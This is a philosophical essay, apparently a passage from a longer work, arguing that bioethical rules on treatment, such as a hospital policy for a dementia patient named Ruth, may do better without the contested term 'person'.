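Beauchamp (1999) had already made part of this case in *The Failure of Theories of Personhood*. He distinguished metaphysical persons, who have mental powers such as self-consciousness and rationality, from moral persons, who can judge right and wrong and have motives that others can judge. A dangerous predator or an evil demon might be a metaphysical person without being a moral one. He argued that we cannot infer how a being should be treated from its metaphysical personhood without a bridge principle connecting the two.

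Beauchamp also raised the familiar problem that a demanding threshold excludes many human beings and a lower one admits some animals. On a graded scale, an ape in a language laboratory could rank above a patient with worsening Alzheimer's disease. He avoided this result by denying that moral standing requires personhood of either kind. He argued that the capacity to suffer, or to be emotionally deprived, is enough for some standing, and that both the ape and the patient have it.

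### Keeping the word for theory

In his reply to Blumenthal-Barby, DeGrazia notes that he and Millum stipulated their conception of personhood for use in bioethical theory. Blumenthal-Barby thinks even this use is a mistake.

It makes little difference who is right, because a stipulated word can be replaced by its definition. DeGrazia and Millum could write "being with a narrative identity" instead of "person". Using "person" saves space, and readers of a book on theory can be expected to remember the definition, but the word is riskier in a leaflet for families.

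### Haslanger's method and Kramer's proposal

Kramer agrees that the present concept is unfit for bioethics but would rather repair it. He borrows his approach from the philosopher Sally Haslanger, who asked in 2000 what gender and race are and what we want them to be. She asked what the point is of having a concept such as "woman" and which concept would best serve that purpose, rather than what speakers have in mind when they use the word or which people they actually apply it to. Philosophers call this an ameliorative inquiry.

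Haslanger wanted to understand injustice and help end it, so she proposed that a woman is, roughly, someone whom society subordinates because it takes her body as evidence of a female's role in reproduction. On this definition, a female whom nobody subordinated would not be a woman. Haslanger accepted this because she meant the definition to pick out people who suffer a certain injustice. Her method resembles Carnap's explication, but its purpose can be political as well as scientific.

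Both are forms of what philosophers now call conceptual engineering, which means assessing a concept, proposing a better one and trying to get people to use it. Kramer thinks ordinary people probably apply many concepts by comparison with a typical example, such as judging whether a creature is a bird by how much it resembles a robin. For "person" the typical example is a healthy adult, so everyone else starts at a disadvantage. He would replace the comparison with a definition, and as a first attempt he suggests that a person is a "sentient being whose interests command respect".

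Kramer says this definition would cover patients in a vegetative state, people with cognitive disabilities and human-animal chimeras. But a correctly diagnosed patient in a vegetative state feels nothing and so is not sentient. The diagnosis is often wrong. According to a note in *The End of Personhood*, about 40% of patients whom doctors thought unconscious had some minimal consciousness or later regained it. That is a good reason to treat such patients as if they might be sentient, but it doesn't make all of them persons by Kramer's definition.

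The second half of the definition is also a problem. If every sentient being's interests command respect, mice are persons. If only some do, a nurse can't use the definition to find out whose interests command respect, because she has to know that before she can apply it.

Kramer admits that proposing a concept does not ensure that bioethicists will adopt it. Similarly, most people who know Haslanger's definition of "woman" still use the word in the ordinary way.

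### African relational accounts

Another reply is that Blumenthal-Barby's objections apply only to a Western concept. Nancy Jecker and Caesar Atuire draw on African traditions to argue that community and relationships shape personhood, an idea expressed in the familiar saying "I am because we are" (Sakr, 2025, *Not all persons are persons, yet some non-persons are persons*). On this view, a child like Carla, who has a place in a family, does not have to pass a test of reasoning to be a person. Some African accounts also include animals, ecosystems and social robots, so they need not favour human beings.

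Many of these accounts treat personhood as a matter of degree. The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti held that people achieve personhood rather than receiving it merely by being born human. On his view, how much of a person someone is depends on her moral excellence.

Basing personhood on relationships and basing it on moral excellence can give different answers. A newborn has relationships but has achieved nothing, and a cruel man may have a large family. If rights increased with moral excellence, the newborn would have very few. A defender can reasonably say that personhood in this sense is an honour and that basic protection does not depend on it, but then something else has to explain why the newborn has protection. If relationships explain it, a patient whose relatives have all died could lose protection. Blumenthal-Barby also considers relational accounts and does not think they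 justify keeping the word "person". A committee can take a patient's relationships into account without first using them to decide whether she is a person.

### How readers slide between senses

When a writer stipulates a meaning for "person", the word keeps most of its moral force. Readers who learn that a being meets the definition may start to think of it as one of us, and if it doesn't meet the definition, they may conclude that it doesn't matter morally. The effect of a persuasive definition depends on how the writer argues, but this slippage does not. Even if the writer states the definition carefully at the start, readers can forget it later.

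Sapontzis (1981), in *A Critique of Personhood*, tried to keep two senses of "person" separate by adding a small *d* to the word when it describes a kind of being and a small *e* when it evaluates one. He thought that the descriptive word ordinarily means "human being", while the evaluative one means a being whose interests others must respect. "Human being" can itself be evaluative, as when prison reformers say that prisoners are still human beings. He compared the two senses to "the winning general at Jena" and "the husband of the Empress Josephine". Both phrases refer to Napoleon, but we need historical evidence to know that, because it doesn't follow from what the phrases mean. We would likewise need an argument to show that all and only human beings have the moral status of persons.

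Published examples of critics reading a moral claim into a definition of "person" are easy to find. First Things' *Infanticide and the Deadly Threat of “Personhood Theory”* attacks the view that a person is someone who can value her own life, but adds a moral claim when it restates that view as "if you can't value your own life, your life has less value". Public Discourse (2012), criticising an argument by the philosophers Alberto Giubilini and Francesca Minerva, asks whether grandparents with Alzheimer's disease are still persons if they can't speak or consistently recognise us. Giubilini and Minerva did make a moral claim as well, arguing that killing a newborn can be permissible because it is not a person. DeGrazia and Millum do not, but a reader who sees only their definition could easily assume that they do.

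A definition of "person" may also conflict with people's involuntary perceptions. *Personhood and neuroscience* proposes that the human brain has an innate system for detecting persons, which responds automatically to faces, bodies and certain patterns of behaviour. If so, people will still see a person in a robot with a friendly face, even after being told that it fails the definition. They should also still see one in a patient who no longer knows her own name, which would give her some protection against a careless definition.

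These examples show that slippage happens, but not how often. Researchers could test for slippage by giving two groups of nurses the same policy, with "person" in one version and an invented word in the other, and asking both groups how they would treat the same patient.

### How Americans define a human

The nearest evidence comes from a nationally representative survey of the American public. Evans (2024), in *Personhood and the Public’s Definitions of a Human*, reports that it tested three academic definitions of a human:

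- the theological definition: a being that God made in his image and gave a soul;
- the biological definition: a being with a particular DNA sequence;
- the philosophical definition: a being with certain capacities, which Evans identifies with personhood.

Respondents agreed most with the theological definition and least with the philosophical one. After reading a long paragraph describing the concept of personhood, only 12% agreed with it and another 3% strongly agreed.

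When members of the public mentioned capacities in their own definitions, they tended to choose social ones, such as the ability to love or form friendships, over reasoning and self-awareness. They also said that a human remains a human until death.

Survey respondents who agreed most with the capacities definition were also the most likely to endorse treating humans like objects. This would be expected if such definitions encourage people to disregard those who don't meet them. But this kind of survey can't show which came first, and people who already see human life in terms of costs and benefits may find the definition attractive. The survey was also about what makes someone human, and Warren and Tooley never denied that a newborn is human, so some respondents may have been rejecting a claim that these philosophers do not make. Nobody told respondents to adopt a definition for a limited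 purpose, so the result is only indirect evidence about stipulated definitions.

Evans thinks bioethicists who advise policymakers should follow the public's values because these bioethicists are unelected, while academic writers with no influence on policy are free to hold unpopular views. By this standard, he supports only half of Blumenthal-Barby's replacement for "person". "Respect" fits what most Americans believe, but concern for a being's welfare seems to depend on how rich its mental life is, which varies between people. His standard is reasonable for choosing words that families will have to read, but it is a poor guide to who matters, since the public has been badly wrong about that before.

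### If ethicists stop using the word

Matthews (2024), in *Personhood, Dementia, and Bioethics*, agrees that nobody should tell a family that their mother no longer meets the criteria for personhood. Following the bioethicist Karola Kreitmair, he distinguishes this practical advice from the much larger claim that theorists should give up the concept. He accepts that what ethicists write in journals tends to reach clinics anyway, which he calls the "gap problem". But he thinks the answer is to write better accounts of personhood, because other people will keep using the word whatever ethicists do.

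Matthews uses dementia as his example. Alzheimer's disease usually progresses over eight to ten years, and most people who have it, including some in the moderate stage, keep many of the abilities on a Lockean list. Yet people call dementia a "living death", or say that someone with the diagnosis has already gone. From the 1990s, the psychologist Tom Kitwood and others promoted "person-centred care" to oppose this attitude. They wanted staff to learn about a patient's history, relationships and preferences instead of seeing only a disease. Matthews argues that if ethicists now give up the word "person", they abandon the people who have used it to defend these patients. He also fears that staff who think of a patient as a "welfare subject" will treat her like a child.

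People do not always apply the definitions they endorse, which may explain why so many Americans think dementia destroys a person even though 85% of them didn't endorse a definition based on capacities in Evans's survey. A man may believe that every human being has a soul and still stop visiting his father because "he isn't there any more". Matthews has better evidence of the stigma than of his claim that ordinary people think of persons in Lockean terms. His evidence for that claim is fairly thin, since he infers it from the way we explain one another's behaviour by beliefs and desires.

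He is less convincing when he says that courts need the traditional concept of a person to decide when someone has lost the competence to manage her affairs. A judge can find that a man cannot understand his finances, and appoint a guardian, without any theory of persons. As Sakr points out, the man's legal capacity diminishes without any change in his moral standing.

### A patient with advanced dementia

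Ruth is 86 and has advanced dementia. She does not recognise her daughter and can't follow a conversation. She hums along to old songs on the radio and cries out when nurses turn her in bed. Years ago she signed a directive refusing antibiotics if she ever reached this state, and now she has pneumonia. Suppose the law leaves the hospital some discretion, and it is writing a policy for patients like her. The policy could use a marked technical term, a redefined "person", or neither:

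| Wording | What the policy might say |
|---|---|
| Marked term | A *person-N* is a patient who still has a narrative identity. If a patient is not a person-N, staff follow her earlier written wishes. |
| Redefined "person" | A person is any sentient being whose interests command respect. Staff must protect every person's interests. |
| No such word | Staff must relieve distress, consider what the patient enjoys now and what she asked for earlier, and consult those who know her best. |

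The marked term makes the rule precise. Under it, Ruth gets no antibiotics, because she is almost certainly not a person-N. But the definition doesn't support this rule any more than the opposite one. A doctor could argue that Ruth's old plans are the only ones she has, so the hospital should follow them. Another could argue that she has outlived her plans, so the hospital should go by her present enjoyment. Both accept that she is not a person-N, so whoever writes the policy has to choose between them on other grounds.

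Using the term "person-N" also requires a date on which a patient stops being one, although people with Alzheimer's disease lose their abilities gradually and unevenly. On a busy ward, staff will soon drop the suffix and someone will write "not a person" in the notes, where Ruth's daughter may read it. An unfamiliar word would be safer, though the hospital would then have no reason to include "person" in it. A term with a suffix works better in a research protocol, which a few trained people read with the definition in front of them.

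Redefining "person" to include anyone who can feel pain and pleasure makes Ruth a person and puts the word's moral force in her favor. Calling her a person would please her daughter and could do some good in staff training. But it does not settle whether to give her antibiotics, because her comfort and her earlier wishes are both interests that may command respect. The definition also excludes the man in the next bed if he is permanently unconscious, and his family may conclude that he matters less.

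The hospital could try a graded definition instead. *What is Phenomenological Bioethics?* describes one by the philosopher Fredrik Svenaeus, who calls people with partial dementia "late" persons, those with complete dementia "very late" persons and the brain-dead "post-persons". These grades fit the slow course of dementia, but the term "very late person" would comfort few relatives. The definition still excludes human beings who never develop a narrative sense of self.

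Under the policy without the word "person", staff consider the facts they need to make a decision. These include both Ruth's directive and her enjoyment of the radio, so the people deciding about antibiotics can see that the two conflict and have to say which matters more. The same rule allows staff to follow the unconscious man's earlier wishes. The policy takes longer to apply, because a tired nurse has to consider several questions instead of Kramer's one, but answering his question would not have settled what she should do.

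A list can also leave something out. Suppose a nurse leaves Ruth undressed with the curtain open. Ruth doesn't notice and isn't distressed, yet most people would think the nurse has wronged her. Her earlier wishes may explain why, since she would once have minded very much. But a patient who has been severely disabled from birth and never had a view about privacy has no such wishes. Blumenthal-Barby would appeal to recognition respect, but that restarts the old argument about persons, because someone can ask what gives this patient the standing that calls for respect. The hospital can avoid that argument by requiring staff to close the curtain for every patient, since people with different views of persons can accept that rule.

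Even without the word "person", language can suggest that something has or lacks moral status. *The End of Personification* (van Till and Bunnik, 2024) gives the example of brain cells grown in a dish. Researchers connected the cells to a simulation of the computer game Pong, and headlines said the cells had worked out how to play. One of the researchers spoke of getting them "drunk". Nobody had called the cells persons, but van Till and Bunnik think such language leads people to give them unwarranted moral status. Hospital language can have the opposite effect, as when a note that calls Ruth "a feeder" or "unresponsive" makes staff care less about her without mentioning personhood.

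A hospital would probably do best to keep "person" out of the rules that decide treatment and let staff keep using it in the ordinary way. Vilius Dranseika, Ivars Neiders and Brian Earp suggest something similar in the title of their commentary, which calls for an end to talk of personhood "only in the philosophers' sense" (INCET, *New paper co-authored by Vilius Dranseika*). This policy would also address much of Matthews's concern. If a new nurse says there is nobody left inside Ruth, a colleague can answer that Ruth is still a person without either of them taking this as a claim about narrative identity.
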